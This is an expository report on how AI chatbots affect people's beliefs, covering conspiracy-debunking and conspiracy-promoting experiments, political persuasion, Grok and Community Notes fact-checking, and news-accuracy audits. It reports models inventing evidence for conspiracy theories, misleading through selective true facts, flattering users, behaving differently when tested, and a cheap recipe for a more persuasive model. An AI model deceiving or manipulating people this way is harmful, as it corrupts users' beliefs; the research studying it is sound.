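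Advertising adds to the temptation, as it does on social networks. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, for American users on its free and cheapest paid plans, and promised that they would not influence the answers. Anthropic said at about the same time that it would keep Claude free of advertisements. A company can keep OpenAI's promise and still be under pressure to build a chatbot that people enjoy returning to, because more visits bring in more advertising revenue.

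Even competition over quality can reward guessing. Forlini notes that topping a leaderboard helps a company win customers. If the leaderboard gives no credit for "I don't know", a company that trains its model to admit ignorance will fall behind one that lets its model guess. No company can fix this alone, so Kalai and colleagues want to change the benchmarks.

Companies also have a direct interest in how their models answer some questions. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* warns that developers will be tempted to train away any concerns their models might express about AI development. It compares a good AI adviser to a doctor, who serves the patient's health even when the patient would rather hear something else. However, professional bodies can punish doctors who fail in this duty.

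So companies profit most from accuracy where customers can see mistakes, and from pleasing people where they can't. This fits the test results fairly well, since models are strongest in mathematics and programming and weakest in matters of judgement. But the shortage of training data for matters of judgement would explain much of that difference without any commercial motive.

### What the companies promise

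OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, organises its rules around five values, two of which bear on reasoning. The value of honesty and transparency requires the model to tell the truth about its knowledge, actions and doubts. The value of human agency requires it to help people understand things and make their own choices, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Unless a user asks it to argue for one side, the model should approach questions objectively and shouldn't take a side merely because it thinks the user would like to hear it.

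The new Spec also warns against two opposite mistakes, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. A model that seeks "immediate approval" fails people when they most need help, while one that privately decides what they "really" want substitutes its judgement for theirs. If someone asks for help with an angry email, the model can mention that they might regret sending it, then leave the decision to them. Mowshowitz thinks many of the Spec's new examples are too easy to teach a model what to do when two values really conflict.

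Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on explaining the reasons for good behaviour than on rules. It sets a stricter standard of honesty than most people hold themselves to, and forbids even white lies, such as telling someone you love a disappointing present. It asks Claude to express neither more nor less confidence than it has, and not to create false impressions through selective emphasis or misleading wording. Because Claude talks to so many people, the constitution also asks it to be wary of promoting its own views and to encourage people to think for themselves rather than rely on it.

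These are close to the standards Evans and colleagues asked for in 2021, and no law required either company to adopt them. They are also aims that models can fall short of. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and its earlier guideline on flattery didn't prevent the GPT-4o update.

Publishing the rules at least gives outsiders something to test against. Forethought's proposed tests of epistemic virtue would detect flattery. To check calibration, a tester can collect the model's probabilities on several hundred questions that will resolve within a few months and compare them with what happens. Repeating both tests after every update would show whether a company had lowered its standards, and the archived web pages that exposed OpenAI's changing figures suggest that outsiders can catch such changes. The promise to support independent thinking is the hardest to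 check because it concerns the user. Testing it would require a randomised trial in which some people used the assistant for months and then worked without it.

Tests like these can still be falsely reassuring. A model may behave differently when it detects a test. After publishing the Astra system card, OpenAI added a note that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". A tester with a new account also can't see how an assistant behaves after remembering a user's opinions for a year. Real conversations would be better evidence, but they are private and the companies hold nearly all of them.

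## Whether conversations with AI move people toward the truth

Even an accurate assistant does little for collective reasoning if people ignore it whenever it contradicts them. Conspiracy theories are a hard test of whether people will listen. Psychologists have often explained belief in them by the needs they meet, such as the need to feel certain or unique. If that's right, evidence should barely change believers' minds.

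Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they were too general to address the particular evidence that convinced believers, who often know a lot about their theory. A language model can respond to each person's own reasons.

The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. The model, GPT-4 Turbo, condensed each answer into a short statement, which participants rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers excluded anyone who rated their statement below 50. Some of the rest then had three rounds of conversation in which the model tried to talk them out of the theory, while a control group discussed a neutral topic with it. The conversations took about eight minutes, and everyone knew they were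 talking to an AI.

In the first experiment, belief fell by 21% among people who discussed their theory and by 1% in the control group, a difference of 16.8 points. More than a quarter of those who discussed their theory ended up below 50. A second, larger experiment found a difference of 12.3 points. When the researchers contacted the first experiment's participants again after ten days and after two months, belief had not risen again. The conversations also reduced belief in theories about fraud in the 2020 election. The effect was smaller, about 6 points, among people who rated their theory as most important to them. According to the Science Media Centre, a later fact-check of a sample of the model's arguments found that 99% were true.

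These figures may change slightly. In 2026 *Science*, which had published the paper, issued an expression of concern after the researchers reported errors. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that they had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding mistake had added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026 the researchers added corrected data to the study's archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and the researchers still report a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, Brendan Nyhan, one of the political scientists who expect AI to change public opinion very little, says he and his students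 have reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

### What changed people's minds

*Just the facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2025) tested eight versions of the conversations on 1,297 people to find out why they worked. The effect survived when the model stated that its goal was to change people's minds, when it kept its explanations short, and when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. The effect disappeared only when the model had to persuade people without presenting counterevidence.

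Participants might instead have been deferring to a machine they considered neutral. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 955 people and found that the conversations also reduced conspiracy beliefs among those who thought they were talking to a human. This is some evidence against Williams's suggestion that people listen to chatbots partly because being corrected by a machine is less humiliating. But a model is just as patient and polite when people mistake it for a human, so its manner may still matter.

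Evidence can also persuade people whose belief is tied to their party. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) had a model discuss the 2020 election with Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud. The conversations reduced their confidence in these claims more than a simple statement that the claims were wrong did. Tailoring the arguments to each person's values worked no better than tailoring the information. The firmest deniers changed their minds the most, perhaps partly because they had the most room to change.

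### Conspiracy theories about breaking news

If these conversations persuade people through evidence, they should be least useful just after a shocking event, when theories spread quickly and little is known. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the days after a gunman shot and injured Donald Trump in July 2024, and again after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The participants were 472 people with conspiratorial views about the first event and 1,042 with such views about the second. About half discussed their views with a version of Google's Gemini that tried to change their minds. Others read a list of 15 facts about the event, or debated with the model whether cats or dogs make better companions.

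In both experiments, belief fell by about 7 points more among people who discussed the event than among those who discussed pets, and by about 6 points more than among those who read the list. The effect was roughly half as large as for older conspiracy theories. Because so little was known about Trump's attacker, the model used fewer facts and more often advised people to wait for evidence or to check how reliable their sources were.

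The later effects were mixed. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, there was a second, and people who had discussed the first with the model had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the second would stay hidden. About a month after the Kirk experiment, the researchers looked for a similar effect following a mass shooting at a church in Michigan and found none. Participants' belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for who had returned to the survey.

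Believing a conspiracy theory less doesn't always make someone's beliefs more accurate. Costello and colleagues point out that some unfolding events may turn out to be real conspiracies, and the model had instructions to argue against the theories regardless. In 34 conversations, its replies included the false claim that Kirk had not been murdered, probably because he was alive when its developers collected its training data. Its advice to wait for better evidence was safer because waiting is sensible whether or not there was a conspiracy.

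### Arguing for the conspiracy

In all these experiments, the model argued for the side the researchers thought was right. The results therefore can't show whether it persuaded people because its arguments were true or because they sounded convincing.

The truth may have an advantage, because true claims usually have more and better evidence behind them and people respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones. But a liar can invent whatever evidence would be most convincing, and people can't easily check it in the middle of a conversation.

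*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) compared AI arguing for conspiracy theories with AI arguing against them in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only those who rated it between 25 and 75. This let them randomly assign a model to argue for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

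The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and the instructions allowed it to invent evidence. After a conversation of about five minutes, belief in the theory fell by an average of 12.1 points when the model argued against it and rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it. The sizes of these effects were not statistically significantly different. In the second experiment, the researchers gave the same instructions to the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had released. It argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where they told it to, and the results were similar, at −12.9 and +11.9 points, so OpenAI's safeguards made no clear difference.

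One participant in the second experiment was 49% sure that the government controls people's behaviour with "chemtrails", chemicals supposedly sprayed from aircraft. After GPT-4o agreed and supplied made-up evidence, the participant was 99% sure.

In the first experiment, one advantage of arguing for the truth was that it more often changed people's beliefs by a large amount. Of the people who heard the case against their theory, 16% moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguing for a theory more often produced a small change, which suggests that it persuaded many people that the theory might have some truth to it but fully convinced fewer of them.

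Participants showed little sign of noticing when the model was misleading them. In the first two experiments, they rated its arguments as stronger and more informative when it argued for the conspiracy theory. But across all four experiments, counting only conversations in which the model followed its instructions, their overall ratings were somewhat higher when it argued against the theory. The evidence is therefore mixed on which kind of conversation people prefer.

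Conversations with AI tend to move undecided people toward whatever the AI argues, and true claims aren't reliably more convincing than false ones. Whether people end up with more accurate beliefs therefore depends mainly on whether the AI is honest and well informed. The researchers had to tell these models to mislead people, so the results don't show that ordinary chatbots usually do. Participants also heard only one side and had chosen a subject on which they were undecided, so people with firmer views might be harder to move. Those who trusted AI more moved further in either direction, while frequent users of AI moved less. Political views made no clear difference.

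### Telling the model to be accurate

The third experiment repeated the second, except that the model, which had been allowed to invent evidence, was now instructed to "always use accurate and truthful arguments". This is a simple truth constraint, an instruction or training rule that lets a model persuade only with accurate claims. Arguing against the theory still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but arguing for it now raised belief by only 4.6.

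There were two reasons for this. First, the model didn't argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. Often it began to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points. Second, in the other 85%, the model argued for the theory but had only 64% of the effect it had when it was free to lie.

Costello and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to the conversations in which the model didn't comply, but their figures suggest that weaker arguments mattered at least as much. Without the constraint, arguing for the theory raised belief by 11.9 points. At 64% of that effect, the weaker arguments would raise it by about 7.6 points, a reduction of roughly 4. Including the 15% of conversations that went the other way, which lowered belief by 14.4 points, gives an average increase of 4.3 points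 (0.85 × 7.6 − 0.15 × 14.4), close to the 4.6 the researchers measured. Non-compliance therefore accounts for only about another 3 points of the reduction.

This experiment is weaker evidence than the others. The researchers had not registered their plans for it in advance, so they describe its results as exploratory. They also recruited its participants separately, who were on average about 11 years younger than those in the second experiment. However, arguing against the theory had about the same effect in all three experiments, which makes it less likely that the difference in participants explains the result. Within the third experiment, the researchers still randomly assigned the side each person heard.

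The fourth experiment used four of the most advanced models of the time and again allowed them to invent evidence. The table shows what happened in all four experiments when the researchers told a model to argue for the conspiracy theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | Supporting claims that were false | Average change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 97% | 26.5% | +13.6 |
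| GPT-4o, ordinary version | 97% | 22.8% | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 85% | 5.9% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 mostly did not follow the instruction. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and refused outright in 15.6%, so people came away believing the theory less. Evidently a developer can build something like a truth constraint into a model that can hold even when a user asks the model to lie. But the other three companies either had not done this or had not succeeded. Newer models, which may behave differently, have since replaced all four.

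### Sharing and corrections

False beliefs harm collective reasoning more if people pass them on. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to post it. When the model argued against the theory, the proportion of people willing to post in its favour fell by 24 points, and the proportion willing to post against it rose by 22. When Claude, Grok or Gemini argued for the theory, the proportion willing to post in its favour rose by 4 to 9 points, and none of these increases was statistically significant.

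Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. If people behave this way on real platforms, they would spread the accurate things they learn from AI more than the inaccurate ones. This is the study's best evidence for a truth advantage. A drawback of this caution is that nobody else will correct a false belief that someone keeps private.

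To correct the false beliefs they had caused, the researchers first told participants that the model might have used made-up information. GPT-4o then read the transcript and rebutted each false claim in a second conversation. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points below where it had started. The participant who had become 99% sure about chemtrails ended at 10%.

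In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the case against their theory went through the same kind of correction, and it did not undo what they had learned. This suggests that people do not simply believe whichever AI they heard last. The corrections also had unusual advantages. They came within minutes, reached everyone and revealed the deception, while fact-checks of real rumours are usually much slower and reach far fewer people.

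### Persuasion and accuracy in politics

On most political questions, unlike conspiracy theories, true facts support more than one side. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examines what makes a model persuasive on such questions. It appears to be the study Burn-Murdoch used to set the weights in his simulation. Its 76,977 British participants discussed political issues with 19 models, each instructed to persuade them of a particular position. The researchers then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims from these conversations.

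The conversations moved people's views by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. After a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, whereas the effect on conspiracy beliefs had hardly faded after two months. This may be because people hear opposing political arguments more often in the following weeks than new arguments about the moon landings.

The researchers compared eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to people's moral values. Giving people a lot of facts and evidence worked best. It was 27% more persuasive than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. Tailoring arguments to the individual, the use of AI that many people fear most, added less than one point.

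Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. This version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

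False claims do not appear to be more persuasive than true ones. When the researchers told a version of Meta's Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, the number of false claims also made no detectable difference to persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore think that inaccuracy is more likely a by-product of making many claims than a cause of persuasion. A model that has to produce 25 facts in nine minutes probably runs out of solid ones and starts adding dubious ones. The models that argued for conspiracy theories fit this explanation, since Gemini made false claims about twice as often as Claude and was no more persuasive.

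This means honest assistants needn't be much less persuasive than dishonest ones when there are plenty of true facts to use. It may also explain why the truth constraint weakened arguments for conspiracy theories. The constrained model made almost as many claims as before, about 12 per conversation, but true evidence for a false theory is scarce and tends to be weak. On a question such as rent control, the same constraint would probably leave both sides with persuasive arguments.

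A company that trains its assistant to persuade people may unintentionally make it less truthful. This trade-off isn't inevitable, however. In one study, training models to imitate successful conversations improved accuracy by about 5 points and left persuasiveness roughly the same.

Persuasive models are also cheap to build. The researchers took a small model that anyone can download, had it write at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and used a second model to pick the one most likely to change the person's mind. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A truth constraint in ChatGPT or Claude would not stop someone from using a model like this to mislead people.

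Opinions about candidates seem harder to change. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) studied chatbots that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points toward Harris after about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot. This fits the view that party loyalty limits how much good or harm AI can do in elections.

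### Misleading people with true facts

Even when the model had to be accurate, it raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points. Some of its claims were false, but they don't seem to be the main reason. Costello and colleagues found that the most accurate quarter of the conversations in which the model argued for a theory still raised belief by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. The model could mislead people by emphasising suggestive facts and leaving out context, which the researchers call "paltering".

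A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose ten independent facts bear on whether a council closed polling stations in order to stop people from voting. Three are each twice as likely if it did, and the other seven are each twice as likely if it didn't. A resident who starts at even odds and hears all ten should end at odds of 2³ to 2⁷, or 1 to 16, a probability of about 6%. If the assistant mentions only the first three, the odds become 8 to 1, or about 89%. A fact-checker who examined the assistant's claims one at a time would find nothing to correct, because all three are true.

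Anthropic's rule against selective emphasis covers a model that tells someone only three of ten relevant facts, but testers can't see whether a model follows the rule by checking each claim on its own. Finnveden's proposal to quiz people after a conversation would help, since someone who had heard only three of the facts would do badly on questions about the other seven.

A developer could go further and train a model not to argue for false conclusions, which is roughly how GPT-5.2 behaved. This works well for the claim that the moon landings were faked, but some participants had named the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which is still disputed. A model that refuses to argue for anything its developer considers false gives the developer the kind of authority over public belief that critics of AI worry about. A calibrated assistant could instead say how likely each answer is,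 but nearly all of these experiments assigned the model a side to argue.

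## How well AI fact-checking works in public use

On X, users choose which posts Grok checks, and Grok reaches its own verdict rather than defending an assigned side. This makes the site a large natural test of AI fact-checking. The test is imperfect because nobody has established whether most of the posts are true, and because Grok's owners keep changing the model.

### Who asks, and how often the bots are right

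*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) analysed more than 1.5 million English-language requests that X users made to Grok and Perplexity in 2025. Republicans were 59% more likely than Democrats to ask Grok, and Democrats were 16% more likely to ask Perplexity, according to a summary by Rand. Supporters of both parties mostly questioned posts by Republicans, and both bots rated Republicans' posts inaccurate more often than Democrats'. Grok's verdicts therefore don't seem to favour Republicans, even though Republicans are more likely to use it.

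When both bots rated the same post, they gave the same rating 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one called the post true and the other called it false. In the remaining third, the ratings differed by less. Matthews would expect less disagreement, but posts that people question are probably harder to rate than average.

Wack and Warren found more agreement in their data from early 2026. They had a Perplexity model check a sample of Grok's verdicts, and where it could reach a conclusion, it agreed with Grok on 84% of the posts Grok had called true and 80% of those Grok had called false. Leaving out the milder disagreements in the 2025 data gives a similar result, with the bots agreeing in 79% of cases (52.6 of every 66.2). When both bots give a clear verdict, they usually agree, though they may both be relying on the same mistaken article.

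Renault and colleagues hired three professional fact-checkers to compare with Grok. In the latest version of the study, which Wack and Warren cite, the three rated 188 posts. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. Raters could choose from more than two verdicts, so these figures shouldn't be compared with a coin toss. Because the fact-checkers disagreed with each other so often, no bot could have agreed with them much more often than Grok did. Grok was about as close to the professionals as they were to each other, but the study's agreement rates don't show how often any of them were right.

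Professional fact-checkers also make mistakes. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, faulted Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia, for stating that physics is traditionally the first prize presented at the Nobel ceremony. In *We're not taking the fact-checking powers of AI seriously enough*, Caulfield argues that the statement was not a hallucination.

Grok is weaker at showing its evidence. Wack and Warren found that 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. Grok declined to give a verdict on only 2.1% of posts, and called another 20% mixed. If it told a voter that "reports confirm" the closure of ten polling stations when there was only one report, the voter couldn't tell from the answer.

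In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks changed beliefs about as much as professional ones do. When participants knew that a check came from Grok, their responses split along party lines, which didn't happen with Perplexity. This split probably also occurs on X, where users always know which bot they are reading. He, Horne and Nevo (2026) found in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* that AI checks lowered trust in false headlines, but that wrong and inconclusive checks also changed how much people trusted a headline.

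### Why it matters to confirm true posts

About half of the posts that people question are true, judging by the 19,042 on which Grok gave a clear verdict. Some of the people asking were not really in doubt. A language model classified about a quarter of the requests as rhetorical, for example because the user was mocking the poster. Excluding these requests raises the share of true posts from 51.4% to 53.2%.

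Other systems rarely confirm claims. Wack and Warren found that only 8% of about 116,000 verdicts from 39 professional fact-checking organisations were "true". The share fell from 13% in 2015–2018 to 5% in 2022–2024. An organisation with ten staff can reasonably spend its time on harmful falsehoods. But the share rated true depends heavily on who chooses the claims. Wisconsin Watch, which gives yes-or-no answers to readers' questions, rated 73.7% of the claims in them true.

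Confirming true stories matters because people are worse at recognising true news than false news, according to a review of 67 articles that Wack and Warren cite. They also cite an experiment in which putting warnings on some false headlines made the unlabelled ones seem more accurate. Readers evidently take the absence of a warning as a sign that a story is true, which makes sense only if somebody has checked most stories.

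On X, the absence of a Community Note is almost no evidence that a post is true. Among posts that Grok judged false, 7.0% displayed a note, compared with 1.6% of those it judged true. If Grok's verdicts are all correct, a questioned post has a 51.4% chance of being true, and learning that it has no note raises this only to (0.514 × 0.984) / (0.514 × 0.984 + 0.486 × 0.930), or 52.8%.

Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes to say that a questioned post was accurate, and raters marked these "Helpful" more often than notes flagging a post as misleading (60.6% of ratings against 50.0%). X displayed none of the notes supporting a post because its rules exclude them, though the company says it plans to change this. For now, Grok is the only one of these systems that regularly tells people a post they doubted is true.

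### How Community Notes chooses what to show

If X displayed whichever notes got the most votes, the larger political camp would decide what everyone read. Instead, its software uses a technique called matrix factorisation to estimate how each rater's outlook affects their ratings. In its basic form, it predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n* as

rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

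Here μ is the average rating and *i*ᵤ is how generously the user rates. The software places users and notes on a scale, at positions *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ, based on who tends to agree with whom. It receives no information about politics, but the scale usually resembles left and right. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the part of a note's helpfulness that neither these positions nor the user's generosity explains, and X displays the note only if *i*ₙ is high enough.

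Suppose two notes are each rated by 100 people, 90 on the left and 10 on the right. Note A is liked by 80% of the left and 20% of the right, while note B is liked by 65% of each. In a simple vote, A wins by 74% to 65%. The model attributes much of A's support to the raters' political outlook and scores A near 50%, the midpoint between the two sides' approval rates, so B wins.

Waiting for opponents to agree on a note takes time, and most notes are never displayed. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) studied 69,157 posts that users had asked Grok about in spring 2025. Volunteers wrote notes on 4.9% of the posts, and fewer than one in five of those notes was displayed. The first displayed note typically came 21 hours after the post. Grok took under three minutes to reply at the time, and about one minute by early 2026.

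However, Grok's speed helps only after someone asks it to verify a post. Users typically asked roughly six hours after the post appeared, when many people had already read it.

Few people see Grok's answers, either. The median Grok reply in Bobek and colleagues' data had 44 views and no likes, because most replies sit deep in a thread. A displayed note appears directly under the post, where everyone who sees the post can read it. About 77% of the users appeared only once in the sample, although a random sample of replies will miss many people's other requests. The number of requests about a post made no detectable difference to whether it later displayed a note, so Grok's users don't seem to influence the volunteers.

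### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has also let AI systems write notes, though human raters still decide which ones appear. AI's share of notes rated helpful rose from 11% in December 2025 to about 18% in early January 2026, according to Indicator, so people with different outlooks accept many AI-written notes. AI now writes about half of all notes.

AI writers will probably reduce delays less than one might expect. In Wack and Warren's sample, half of the notes existed within about half an hour of the first question to Grok, but the median displayed note didn't appear until 7.3 hours after that question. Most of the delay therefore seems to come from waiting for ratings, which AI writers can't speed up. They could even lengthen the wait if many more notes compete for the same raters' attention. Forethought's idea of displaying notes based on predicted ratings would avoid the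 wait, but a wrong prediction would show everyone a bad note.

A note can do harm before raters finish judging it. Columbia Journalism Review describes one that was wrong about a video of a protest in October 2025. Users shared screenshots of it while raters were still judging it, and it led people to accuse the broadcaster MSNBC of manipulation.

Grok may also be drawing people away from Community Notes. In a working paper that Indicator describes, Zhou and Hou used data from the three months before Grok's launch on X to project participation without Grok. Over the next three months, the numbers of contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes all fell below the projection. Three months is a short basis for a projection, though, and Indicator reports that the programme was already declining slowly. Renault and colleagues saw a similar fall but don't claim that Grok caused it.

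### Accuracy on the day's news

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested how well chatbots keep up with the news. For two weeks in February 2026, they turned each day's BBC stories into multiple-choice questions and asked six chatbots that could search the web to answer them. The 2,100 questions came from six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish.

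On a test about stories a few hours old, the best four chatbots got more than 90% right, led by Gemini 3 Flash at 95.6% and Grok 4 at 95.0%. GPT-5 scored 85.0%. Newer models have replaced most of these, and the researchers had no human scores for comparison. Even so, 95% is impressive, since the best systems scored about 60% on a similar test in 2022.

Real users don't get five answer options to choose from. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the options from one day's questions, the models' average accuracy fell from 87% to about 70%. The strongest models lost 11 to 13 percentage points.

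Accuracy was also lower in Hindi (79%) than in the other languages (89% to 91%). The chatbots understood Hindi well, but their searches often led to English sources, and they cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. One BBC Hindi article reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but the chatbots repeated the figure of 10% to 12% from English sources. Suzgun and colleagues call such answers "smart wrong" because they match a real source but not the one in question. A user who learned the English figure wouldn't necessarily have been misinformed. The researchers ran their searches from the United States, which may have made the problem look worse than it is in India.

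Over 70% of errors arose because the chatbot found no useful source or relied on one other than the right article. When it found the right article, it nearly always read it correctly. Without web search, accuracy on the North American questions fell to between 51% and 61%.

The worst results came from questions that contained a false premise. One question asked what share of Project 2025, a conservative policy plan, the White House had carried out "according to the Heritage Foundation". The figure in the article, 53%, came from a different organisation, so the right answer was that there wasn't enough information. On questions like this, four chatbots that had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions scored between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4). GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet noticed it 78% of the time, which would at least have warned the user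 that something was wrong, but chose the right answer only 46% of the time.

This matters less when a user asks about the premise itself, as in "@grok is this true?", than when someone already believes the post about the polling stations and asks which ten have closed.

### Pictures, wars and the need for human fact-checkers

Chatbots are particularly weak at checking images. In February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began putting questions to ChatGPT, Grok and several versions of Gemini just before it published its own articles on the same claims. In five months it recorded 39 major errors, mostly about pictures and videos. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model accepted an AI-generated picture of a damaged window on a Ryanair plane as real, and Grok mistook a fire in Glasgow for an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv.

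Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it asked, so readers can't calculate an error rate from the 39 errors. Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a channel meant for developers, and said the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when Google tried them later. OpenAI made a similar objection and added that giving a chatbot a link to a post is different from giving it the picture.

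Only about 5% of the answered requests in Wack and Warren's sample were about whether a picture or video was authentic, so this weakness affects few requests. It is more serious in wartime, when old and fake footage spreads quickly. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts from the first days of that war and found that Grok gave inaccurate and contradictory answers. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Grok's accuracy was still mixed during the larger war of 2026, and that its replies drew on professional fact-checkers' work.

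DeVerna and Yan (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, show how much that work can help. They asked 15 models to predict PolitiFact's ratings of more than 6,000 claims, on its six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They scored the models by macro F1, the average of separate scores for the six ratings. A model scores well on a rating only if it finds most of the claims that PolitiFact gave that rating and includes few others. A perfect model gets 1, and random guessing would get about 0.17 if all six ratings were equally common.

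Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that models scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3 when they checked claims that PolitiFact had rated from memory alone. Extra reasoning added only 0.06 on average, and web search gave moderate gains, even though PolitiFact's verdicts were online. The best set-up's score rose from 0.27 to 0.90 when the researchers supplied relevant summaries of PolitiFact's articles.

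The last result is good evidence that AI can pass on fact-checkers' work, but not that it can replace them. The summaries came from the same organisation whose verdicts the models were trying to predict, so the models mainly had to match each claim to the right article and read off the answer. Similarly, in Full Fact's tests, all the chatbots that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected themselves after Full Fact published its article on it. But corrections could introduce new errors. Grok withdrew a quotation it had wrongly attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, and then denied that he was the mayor.

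If assistants depend on fact-checkers to this extent, the closure of more than thirty fact-checking projects in 2025 could make AI answers worse too.

### Why the audits disagree

Some news reports suggest that chatbots are right 95% of the time, while others suggest that they are wrong 90% of the time. The low scores come mostly from audits by organisations outside the AI industry. The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), in which journalists from 22 broadcasters judged answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tests whether chatbots repeat false claims that are spreading online. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on a Forum AI study that covered more than 3,100 questions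 about the news.

| Test | Questions | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzgun and colleagues, best four chatbots | Multiple choice, same-day BBC news | Choosing the wrong option | 4–10% |
| NewsGuard, 11 chatbots | Ten false claims in the news | Repeating the false claim | over 28% |
| EBU, four assistants | News questions in 14 languages | A major inaccuracy | 20% |
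| EBU, same answers | As above | Any significant problem, including poor sourcing | 45% |
| Forum AI, four chatbots | Elections | At least one factual error | 36% |
| Forum AI, same answers | As above | A failure of accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

Much of the variation in reported failure rates comes from how failure is defined. The same set of EBU answers has a failure rate of 20% or 45%, depending on whether poor sourcing counts. One product can also affect the overall rate. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while every other assistant was below 25%, according to the full report by the EBU and BBC.

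Longer answers are also more likely to include an error. A multiple-choice answer contains one claim, but a chatbot's reply usually contains many. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, a reply with ten claims has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of including at least one error. A chatbot could therefore get 95% of individual facts right and still do about as badly as Forum AI found.

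In May 2026, Lenz Research put 1,000 claims from users to five models. The models failed to agree unanimously on 67% of them, as Particle.news' *Study Finds Top AI Models Disagree on Two‑Thirds of Real‑World Fact Checks* reports. This could happen even if each model independently gave the usual verdict 80% of the time, because all five would then give it on only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of claims. It is more worrying that on about a third of the claims, at least two models were two or more steps apart on a four-step scale.

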